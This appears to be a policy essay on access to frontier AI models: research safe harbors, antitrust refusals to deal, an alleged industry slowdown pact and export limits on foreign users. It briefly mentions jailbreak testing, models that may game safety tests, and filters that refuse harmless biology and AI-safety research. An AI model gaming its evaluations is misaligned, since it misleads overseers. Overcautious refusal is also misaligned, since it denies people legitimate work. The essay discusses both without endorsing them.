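Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Those who test released models from outside mainly need companies not to punish them for it. Terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, which is what anyone testing for jailbreaks tries to do. Testers can lose their accounts and may fear lawsuits under computer-crime or copyright law.

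*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people in advance. It could also let anyone it suspends appeal.

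American law offers only part of this protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of AI research. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption would not restore a suspended account.

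Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise covers only independent evaluators, and a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak may not count as one.

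A safe harbor permits researchers to test a company's models but does not oblige the company to supply anything. It puts little burden on companies, but it does not help researchers test unreleased models. Researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the developers took no part.

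### When safeguards block legitimate research

A virologist designing a vaccine may ask how a mutation helps a virus enter human cells. A filter may block her because the same answer could help someone make the virus more dangerous. Before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in September, they often blocked harmless questions.

Computer scientists had similar trouble. Some AI safety researchers found that the cybersecurity filter blocked their work on keeping AI agents under control, and others reported refusals when they asked about training small experimental models. Penetration testers could apply for fewer cybersecurity safeguards, but that summer the companies had no comparable public program for people whose work triggered the restrictions on AI research.

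The virologist can argue that a safeguard meant to stop attackers is stopping her instead, but she cannot argue, as an evaluator can, that the public needs her to examine the model. Her argument gives her a good claim to a fair chance to prove who she is, but not to use the model on whatever terms she likes. Some of the proof may already exist, because American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who work with those pathogens. If a company refuses to discuss a virus with someone the government allows to handle it, it should have a better reason than the inconvenience of checking her credentials.

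### Who benefits from scrutiny, and who should do it

Evaluators have a stronger claim than customers because other people depend on what they find. A customer who is refused a model bears most of the loss, but when a company keeps evaluators out, people who have never used the model may face a risk that nobody outside the company has examined. In the June dispute over the jailbreak, for example, an independent team with the prompts and both companies' models could have tested whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Without that test, the public had to choose between Anthropic's account and the government's.

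Kembery and colleagues also argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now is the time to do safety research. Restricting access now, they say, could leave people less prepared for the later models.

By the same reasoning, an evaluator has a claim only to the access her study needs, and she should publish what she finds, which no customer has to do. This reasoning also counts against relying too heavily on embedded evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that a model may do well on safety tests because its training taught it to game them. She argues that people cannot develop standards in a field this young by relying on judgments whose basis they cannot see.

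Companies answer that giving any outsider access creates another way for secrets to leak. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Having researchers work on the company's premises and equipment reduces this danger, since the weights need not leave the building. Publishing their findings would still carry risk, because details such as a model's chains of thought could make the model easier to jailbreak.

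Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, since a rival could learn a lot from a description of how Anthropic trains its models. But a company that decides on its own redactions has a conflict of interest. Under Article 40, the company makes its case and a regulator decides, which protects real secrets without letting the company use secrecy as an excuse to hide embarrassing results.

Deciding who counts as a researcher is harder. Anthropic wants evaluators who have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but takes free access and computing from the companies it evaluates. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

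The Digital Services Act's test would probably exclude Goodfire because it is a commercial firm. It would also exclude a skilled bug hunter who belongs to no institution. The test is too strict for someone who only wants permission to test a public model without losing her account, because she could do little harm with that permission. It may be too lenient for access to a version with its biology safeguards removed, because a university post and a clean funding record do not show that a person can be trusted with it.

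## Must an AI company let its competitors use its models?

An American AI company rarely has to sell its models to a competitor if it decides on its own to refuse. European law offers somewhat more help to a rival that a dominant company has turned away. Both systems are much stricter when competitors agree to withhold something. In September 2026, four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of making such an agreement.

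### The freedom to refuse

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a private business may decide whom to deal with, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Colgate, a soap maker, had refused to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices. The same freedom covers refusing to supply competitors.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint pass. The larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell its lift tickets to the rival, even at full retail price, so the rival could not assemble its own joint pass. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had turned down profitable sales without a good business reason.

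The Court limited this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon gave rivals poor access to its local network. The Court ruled for Verizon and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily or sold that kind of access to the public. The Court also feared that forced sharing would discourage companies from building anything worth sharing, and that judges would have to set prices and terms. With a frontier model, a judge would have to set a price per token, a usage limit and safeguards, then revise them when the next version came out a few months later.

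Anthropic had never sold Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so a rival that wanted it in April would have had the same problem as Verizon's critics. If Anthropic cut a rival off from Fable 5, the rival could at least point out that Anthropic sold that model to everyone else.

### Is a frontier model an essential facility?

Some lower courts recognize a separate duty to share an "essential facility". In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. The appeals court required MCI to prove that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had denied the competitor use of it, and that the monopolist could feasibly provide it. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this test, and in *Trinko* it declined to recognize or reject it.

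A monopoly would be hard to prove. American courts rarely find one when a company has much less than two-thirds of a market, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models. A rival could propose a narrower market, such as models that can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software. Anthropic may have had that market to itself in April, but OpenAI released Astra in September. Antitrust law is concerned with lasting power, and five months is a short time by that standard.

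Unlike Google, a start-up with twenty employees cannot duplicate the model by training its own, but a court would also ask whether the start-up could buy a similar model elsewhere or run an open-weight one. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites a 2025 estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about three months on average, while Bengio and colleagues put the gap at up to a year. For a company that sells a writing assistant, even a year-old model would probably count as a substitute, since courts do not call a facility essential just because it is better than the alternatives. A company that defends banks against the newest attacks has a better argument, because its product might not work with a model that is a few months behind.

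An outright refusal would meet the doctrine's requirement that access be denied. But a security firm that can use Fable 5.2 and wants Mythos 5.2 already has some access, and *Trinko* suggests that the doctrine does not help someone who only wants better terms.

Giving a competitor hosted access is usually feasible, since the company already serves thousands of customers, though it may be short of chips. Security is the more serious objection. The court in *MCI* noted that AT&T had given no legitimate business or technical reason for its refusal. In April, Anthropic had such a reason, because it lacked safeguards that it trusted with Mythos Preview. That reason would be weaker against a rival whose controls matched those of Glasswing's members. Anthropic could not have argued that competitors are inherently unsafe, because it had admitted Google to Glasswing. It could resist a demand for the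 weights much more easily, since it could never take them back.

A rival would therefore probably lose on the question of monopoly before a court considered security. That could change if one company gained a large and lasting lead.

### *Bronner* and Android Auto

European law also generally lets companies choose their customers, but it places special duties on dominant ones. EU courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, a lower threshold than the American one.

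In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper and had no objective justification. The network also had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The Court found that it had substitutes, because Bronner could send its papers by post or sell them in shops. Nor was the network indispensable just because Bronner's circulation was too small to support a network of its own. By the same logic, a start-up could not demand access to a competitor's frontier model just because it lacked the money to train one. It would have to show that a second model would be unprofitable even for a company as large as the first, which would be hard to show because OpenAI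 and Google have each built one.

The court relaxed this rule in February 2025. Enel X, an Italian company, wanted its app for finding and booking car chargers to work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million. The Court of Justice held that Enel X did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps to use. A dominant company's refusal to open such a platform to an app could be unlawful even if the app could survive without it, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

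Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if the work was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to do the work within a reasonable time and could charge for it.

AI companies offer APIs so that other companies can build on their models. A European software firm refused access would therefore cite *Android Auto*, though no court has decided whether a hosted model is that kind of platform. A rival would have a harder case over Mythos Preview, because Anthropic could say that it never opened the model to outside developers in general and that *Bronner* should therefore apply. Anthropic could also defend the refusal on security grounds under either judgment, and the rival would have to prove that Anthropic was dominant.

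### Anthropic and Windsurf

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can lose access to it when the supplier becomes a competitor. Windsurf sold a code editor with a choice of several AI models. In June 2025, Windsurf reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice.

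Anthropic was by then selling its own programming tool, Claude Code, and the press was reporting that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. But as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent. The American Bazaar noted that the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models from launch day.

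The federal appeals court that covers California set out the conditions for such a claim in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Windsurf could have met two of them, because Anthropic had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable business relationship and kept selling the same product to similar customers. But Windsurf would also have had to show that the only conceivable reason for the cutoff was to give up profit now to exclude competition later. Kaplan had offered two other reasons. A supplier short of chips may sensibly favor customers it expects to keep, and few companies want to supply a product that their main rival is about to own.

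Windsurf also had alternatives. It promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to its users at a discount, and those who wanted Claude could buy access from Anthropic themselves and connect it to the editor. This was less convenient and made Windsurf less appealing, but Claude is difficult to call essential when these options existed.

Under the Android Auto judgment, the fact that Windsurf became less attractive to users without Claude would have counted in its favor if Anthropic had been dominant. Anthropic could not have defended the cutoff on security grounds, because it was selling the same models to anyone with a credit card. The dispute ended without going to court. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the company instead, and Windsurf's users got Claude back.

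### Customers who may not compete

AI companies also restrict what customers do with the models they pay for. Under OpenAI's terms, customers own the answers they receive but may not use them to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms are broader and forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, including a competing model. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI for breaking these terms, but said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and comparisons.

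Read literally, a ban on competing products could apply to almost any software company, because a general-purpose model can do many jobs. If Anthropic launched its own product for drafting legal documents, Legion could become a competitor without changing anything. The ban on training competing models is narrower and has a clearer purpose, which is to prevent distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It said they had collected these outputs in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that distillation lets a rival copy in weeks what took years of research, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

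Others see learning from a rival's model as ordinary competition. A car maker may buy a rival's car and take it apart, and AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. American copyright gives the companies little help, because it protects only human authorship and a chatbot's answer may have no human author. They rely mainly on contracts, which do not bind someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website.

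The comparison with cars only partly holds. After taking the car apart, the rival still has to design and build one, whereas a model's answers supply much of what is needed to train a new model. That is a good reason to forbid copying on the scale Anthropic describes, but a poor reason to stop a customer from selling a better code editor. An American court would weigh a ban's effect on competition against its business purpose, and would probably uphold it unless the company had considerable market power.

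However, a newcomer may find that every leading American lab forbids the same thing. This is lawful if each company chose its own terms, even if it copied them from the others. It could be unlawful if the companies agreed on the terms together.

### Why an agreement is different

If Anthropic withholds a model until its safeguards improve, OpenAI can release a similar one and take Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic has a reason not to wait longer than it needs to. If both companies promise to wait, neither loses customers to the other, and customers can't get such a model from either company.

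The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, treats a company acting alone differently from companies acting together. Section 2 applies to a single company only if it has a monopoly or is close to getting one. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even when none of the companies is a monopolist. It can cover agreements about the pace of innovation as well as agreements about prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American car makers for agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled and promised to stop.

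Good intentions do not excuse such an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Companies can still cooperate on safety while remaining free to compete. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a new jailbreak and OpenAI then decides to delay a model, the companies have shared information but made separate decisions. A promise by both to release nothing before January, however, is the kind of agreement Section 1 covers.

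### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide coordination to slow the improvement of AI models. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed with him that day. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

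Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in California on 18 September. They are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They ask for three times their losses, as antitrust law allows, and for an order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

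According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They object only to a private deal between the companies.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a steady stream of improvements as well as for today's model, so if the improvements slow down while the price stays at $20 a month, subscribers get less for the same money. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, notes that the plaintiffs concede a weakness in this argument: the alleged agreement was only days old, so it had not yet affected any product. But they argue that it had already changed the companies' plans for investment and releases.

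Later events have not made this easier to prove. By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which did far better than its predecessor on difficult programming tasks. The plaintiffs must also show that the executives committed their companies to something. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which may be only an opinion. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, who say that he committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Lehane's remark also suggests that the companies were doing more than praising each other. But a court would need to know whether they had discussed limits on development or only safety techniques.

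In early October the companies had been served but had not answered the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference is set for 23 December. No judge has certified a class or ruled on the claims.

Even if subscribers won completely, no company would have to supply a model. In Hohfeld's terms, subscribers have a claim-right that competitors not conspire to withhold products. Once the conspiracy ended, each company could still decide on its own to withhold its best model.

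### A waiver for safety talks

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start the work. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. That is a harsh reading of Amodei's request, because a company that wants to obey the law has good reason to ask what it allows.

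The case for a waiver is that fear of lawsuits can prevent useful cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is invisible because it consists of joint projects that companies narrow, delay or never start. Companies also have less guidance than they used to. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group, the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines.

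Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. Part of the disagreement is about what the companies want. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

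For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies need an exemption from antitrust law to slow or coordinate releases for safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected even to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, and feared that they would soon weigh every other social goal too.

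Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to sue over a plan they have described. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

A review letter would suit a plan to share jailbreaks or test one another's models. It would give less protection to an agreement to delay releases, because it does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who are suing now. Only Congress could protect the companies from those lawsuits. If slowing AI development is necessary, a law that sets the pace for everyone would be easier to defend than an exemption, because the companies that profit from a delay would not decide how long it lasts.

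### Rules that only the large firms have seen

Governments can also give some AI companies an advantage over others. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, and that the coalition argued this secrecy entrenches the biggest labs.

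The advantage is easy to overstate, because few small companies have a model advanced enough for the framework to cover. The large labs undergo the review, and they may have to delay a release while a rival outside the framework goes ahead.

But a company that hopes to reach the frontier next year has to plan for a review now. OpenAI knows the security requirements for a model under review and can prepare for them, while a newcomer may learn them from the press, or from an official after it has finished training. Investors may also hesitate to fund a model when nobody can tell them what would trigger a review. Smaller companies are also at a disadvantage as customers, because a security start-up left off the government's list of trusted partners must compete with firms that have already used a new model for weeks.

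Antitrust law gives these companies little help because it generally allows businesses to ask the government for favorable rules, even if they hope to hurt their competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were therefore free to comment on the draft. The complaint is against the White House, which could address most of it by publishing the threshold for review and the security requirements while keeping its classified tests secret.

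## Do people and governments outside the United States have a claim?

No treaty obliges the United States to let foreigners use an American AI model. The human right to share in scientific progress comes closest, but the United States never ratified the treaty that makes this right binding. The foreign banks and agencies that got access to Claude Mythos in 2026 negotiated for it with Anthropic, the US government or both.

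### The queue for Mythos

Almost all of Project Glasswing's first members were American. The Financial News' *Anthropic says Mythos will be deployed in 15 countries* (2026) names Britain's AI Security Institute as the only foreign institution known to have had the model before June, though The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* mentions a few European partners. The British institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

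Foreign banks could read about this danger but could not use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. In late April, Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged the EU to seek access for European banks, as Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reports. Only some American banks had access then.

Anthropic was willing to admit more organizations, and Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) suggests it meant to include Europeans. But the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 companies. Officials had security concerns and also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic told Axios, for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*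 (2026), that "Compute is not a constraint". Anthropic had itself chosen to keep foreign banks out in early April, but a month later the US government was also an obstacle to their access.

Japan's government asked Washington to give the country's three largest banks access to Mythos, and officials from the banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo in May. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the US promised to consider the request favorably, while a source told Reuters that the banks would have the model within about two weeks. No EU government had access at the time, and euro-zone finance ministers had raised the matter the week before.

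Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June but did not name them. The Financial Times' sources named 14: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven EU members. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The sources also listed NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA was still negotiating. One open question, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

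Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA was shut out.

### The G7 meeting and the slow return

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" about the treatment of non-American users. French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders promised closer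 coordination and asked officials to study the risks to financial stability, but did not agree on the trusted-partner scheme.

When Commerce first relaxed the controls, it cleared Mythos 5 only for American organizations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Most foreign banks still had to wait after it lifted the controls for everyone. In mid-July Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British government on AI in banking, said very few banks in Britain had Mythos and most of those were branches of American lenders. Anthropic told Seers that it had begun supplying organizations abroad and was coordinating further expansion with the US government (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). That month the European Central Bank told euro-zone banks to strengthen their defenses against models like Mythos, which they could not yet use themselves.

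ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency got OpenAI's Astra within about a week of release.

Britain's AI Security Institute meanwhile lost some of its early access to American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. In October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. Until then, the decision had appeared to be Anthropic's own. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's report that the administration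 had since dropped the request. If the request already applied in early September, Anthropic complied and OpenAI did not, because the institute tested Astra before its release.

### Why the United States put its own defenders first

Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. With so little time, some organizations had to get access before others, and a government has a special duty to protect its own power grids and banks. Each organization given access also adds to the risk that someone will steal a login or misuse the model, and American officials can investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one. People in other countries benefit from this arrangement too, because they use so much American software. When Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws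 in its Firefox browser, users in every country got the repairs.

But a German bank also runs its own software, which nobody at Mozilla will check. An attack on that software could spread. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware crippled the American drug maker Merck and the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Leaving foreign defenders exposed can therefore hurt Americans. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point in July when he asked for a more cooperative American approach.

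Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* raises the possibility that the NSA delayed foreign access to a new model so that it could exploit software flaws before they were fixed. An intelligence agency that relies on secret flaws would want to know which of them the model can find, so that it can use those before everyone installs a patch. Leicht offers no evidence that the NSA delayed access for this reason. If it did, the US government kept its allies exposed for longer for its own advantage.

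The security case justifies briefly giving priority to defenders whose failure would harm the most people, but not sorting users by nationality, as the June order did.

### The human right to science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is. In Article 15, its member states recognize everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", agree to respect the freedom of research, and recognize the value of international scientific cooperation. They may meet these obligations gradually, but each must take steps to the maximum of its available resources.

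The UN committee that monitors the Covenant explained the right in its General Comment 25 (2020). It counts both knowledge and material products, such as vaccines, among the benefits of science. It says states should give people access to these benefits without discrimination, above all to applications they need for other rights, such as health and food, and should share benefits with other countries, especially poorer ones. The committee's comments are influential but not binding.

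Suppose a Kenyan hospital wants a frontier model to help diagnose rare diseases. Kenya has ratified the Covenant, so the hospital's patients can ask their government to take reasonable steps, such as negotiating for access or paying for computing power. They cannot invoke the Covenant against Anthropic, because only states are parties to it. States that have joined must regulate companies in their territory, and the committee wants them to make large technology companies check how their activities affect human rights. But Anthropic is an American company, and the United States has not joined. President Jimmy Carter signed the Covenant in 1977, but the Senate has never approved it. A country that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before ratifying, but an order that lasted less than three weeks is unlikely to have done that.

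The Covenant would not guarantee access even if the United States joined. Article 4 allows a state to limit the right by law, in ways compatible with its nature and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee adds that a limit must be proportionate, so a state should choose the least restrictive measure that works. Blocking requests for working cyberattacks until better safeguards exist would probably pass this test. The June letter would probably fail, because it had a doubtful basis in export law and stopped foreigners from asking about anything.

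The right also concerns benefits, which people can often enjoy without using the model. If a patient in Nairobi can get a drug that an American lab designed with Mythos 5, she benefits from it. Her claim to the model itself is stronger when nobody else is likely to use it for her needs, such as research on a disease that is rare in rich countries.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most of the world accepted unequal access to a dangerous technology. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons but agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the option of building such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment,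 materials and information.

The nuclear powers kept this promise in part. South Korea, for example, started with an imported American reactor and now exports its own, and the IAEA helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. But in 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, even to countries that had signed the treaty. Developing countries complained that the exporters were narrowing Article IV without their consent. They had more reason to complain in 2008, when the group exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade although India still had not joined the treaty.

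Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they control. Power reactors usually run on uranium containing less than 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs typically use about 90%. But a centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so suppliers restrict centrifuges. Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap much more in a general-purpose AI model. Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and the same model can also draft contracts and design proteins. A state that withholds the whole model to prevent attacks also blocks all its peaceful uses.

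Hosted access lets Anthropic cut off a foreign customer, whereas Canada could not take back India's plutonium. This makes supplying foreign users safer but leaves them dependent on the supplier. The IAEA has tried to reduce the same dependence in nuclear power. Its fuel bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, keeps uranium for countries that obey the inspection rules but cannot buy fuel because of exceptional events such as a political cutoff. A comparable reserve for AI would need a capable model running on computers that no single government could switch off, and the United States would have to allow the weights to be sent there.

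The larger difference is that no government has promised not to build a frontier model, so none can say that the United States owes it access in return.

### What excluded countries can do

Leicht expects exclusion from frontier AI to become normal. He argues that companies will restrict access to prevent misuse and distillation, and that they will lack the chips to serve everyone. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, he adds, it will also use that control as leverage in trade talks and other disputes. A new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms and a few foreign ones, and later to everyone else. By then those agencies would already be using its successor. He expects the countries that get access last to become poorer and less safe.

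The June order showed that access could depend on American politics, as he had warned. His forecast about scarcity has been less accurate so far. He expected the best models to keep getting more expensive, but Fable 5.2 is more capable than Fable 5 and costs less than Fable 5 did. OpenAI has also opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide.

Leicht's main proposal is that American allies offer an American company cheap power for a data center in return for guaranteed access to its best models. If the company broke its promise, it would be left with an expensive data center and no electricity to run it. If the US government forced the company to break its promise, technology companies would lobby against the order. The plan gives a foreign government something to bargain with, but a contract cannot override an export control. The plan would also put valuable model weights in more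 places, so Leicht wants host countries to improve their data centers' security first.

The EU also has legal leverage. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to have access to Mythos. According to IAPP, the Commission said it would secure access if necessary once its powers to enforce the AI Act began in August. ENISA got the model five weeks after those powers began, though the Commission has not said whether the pressure helped. However, the powers only let officials evaluate a model and do not entitle a European bank to use it.

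Other governments want their own models. RUSI mentions Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and a planned British frontier model backed by companies including the arms maker BAE Systems. A national model can serve local languages well and stay available whatever the US government decides. Building a model that matches Mythos is much harder, and Leicht doubts that mid-sized powers can build frontier systems today.

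Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper alternative to the best American models, though less capable. Singapore's national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A bank that runs Qwen on its own computers does not have to send data to China, and neither the Chinese nor the American government can switch off its copy. The bank still depends on Alibaba to publish the next version, and it would have to check any code the model writes for hidden weaknesses.

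This alternative gives the United States a selfish reason to supply its allies. David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, warned later that month that restricting access endangered America's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, he wrote more bluntly that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules," in a post quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

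## How were earlier dangerous technologies withheld, and what came of it?

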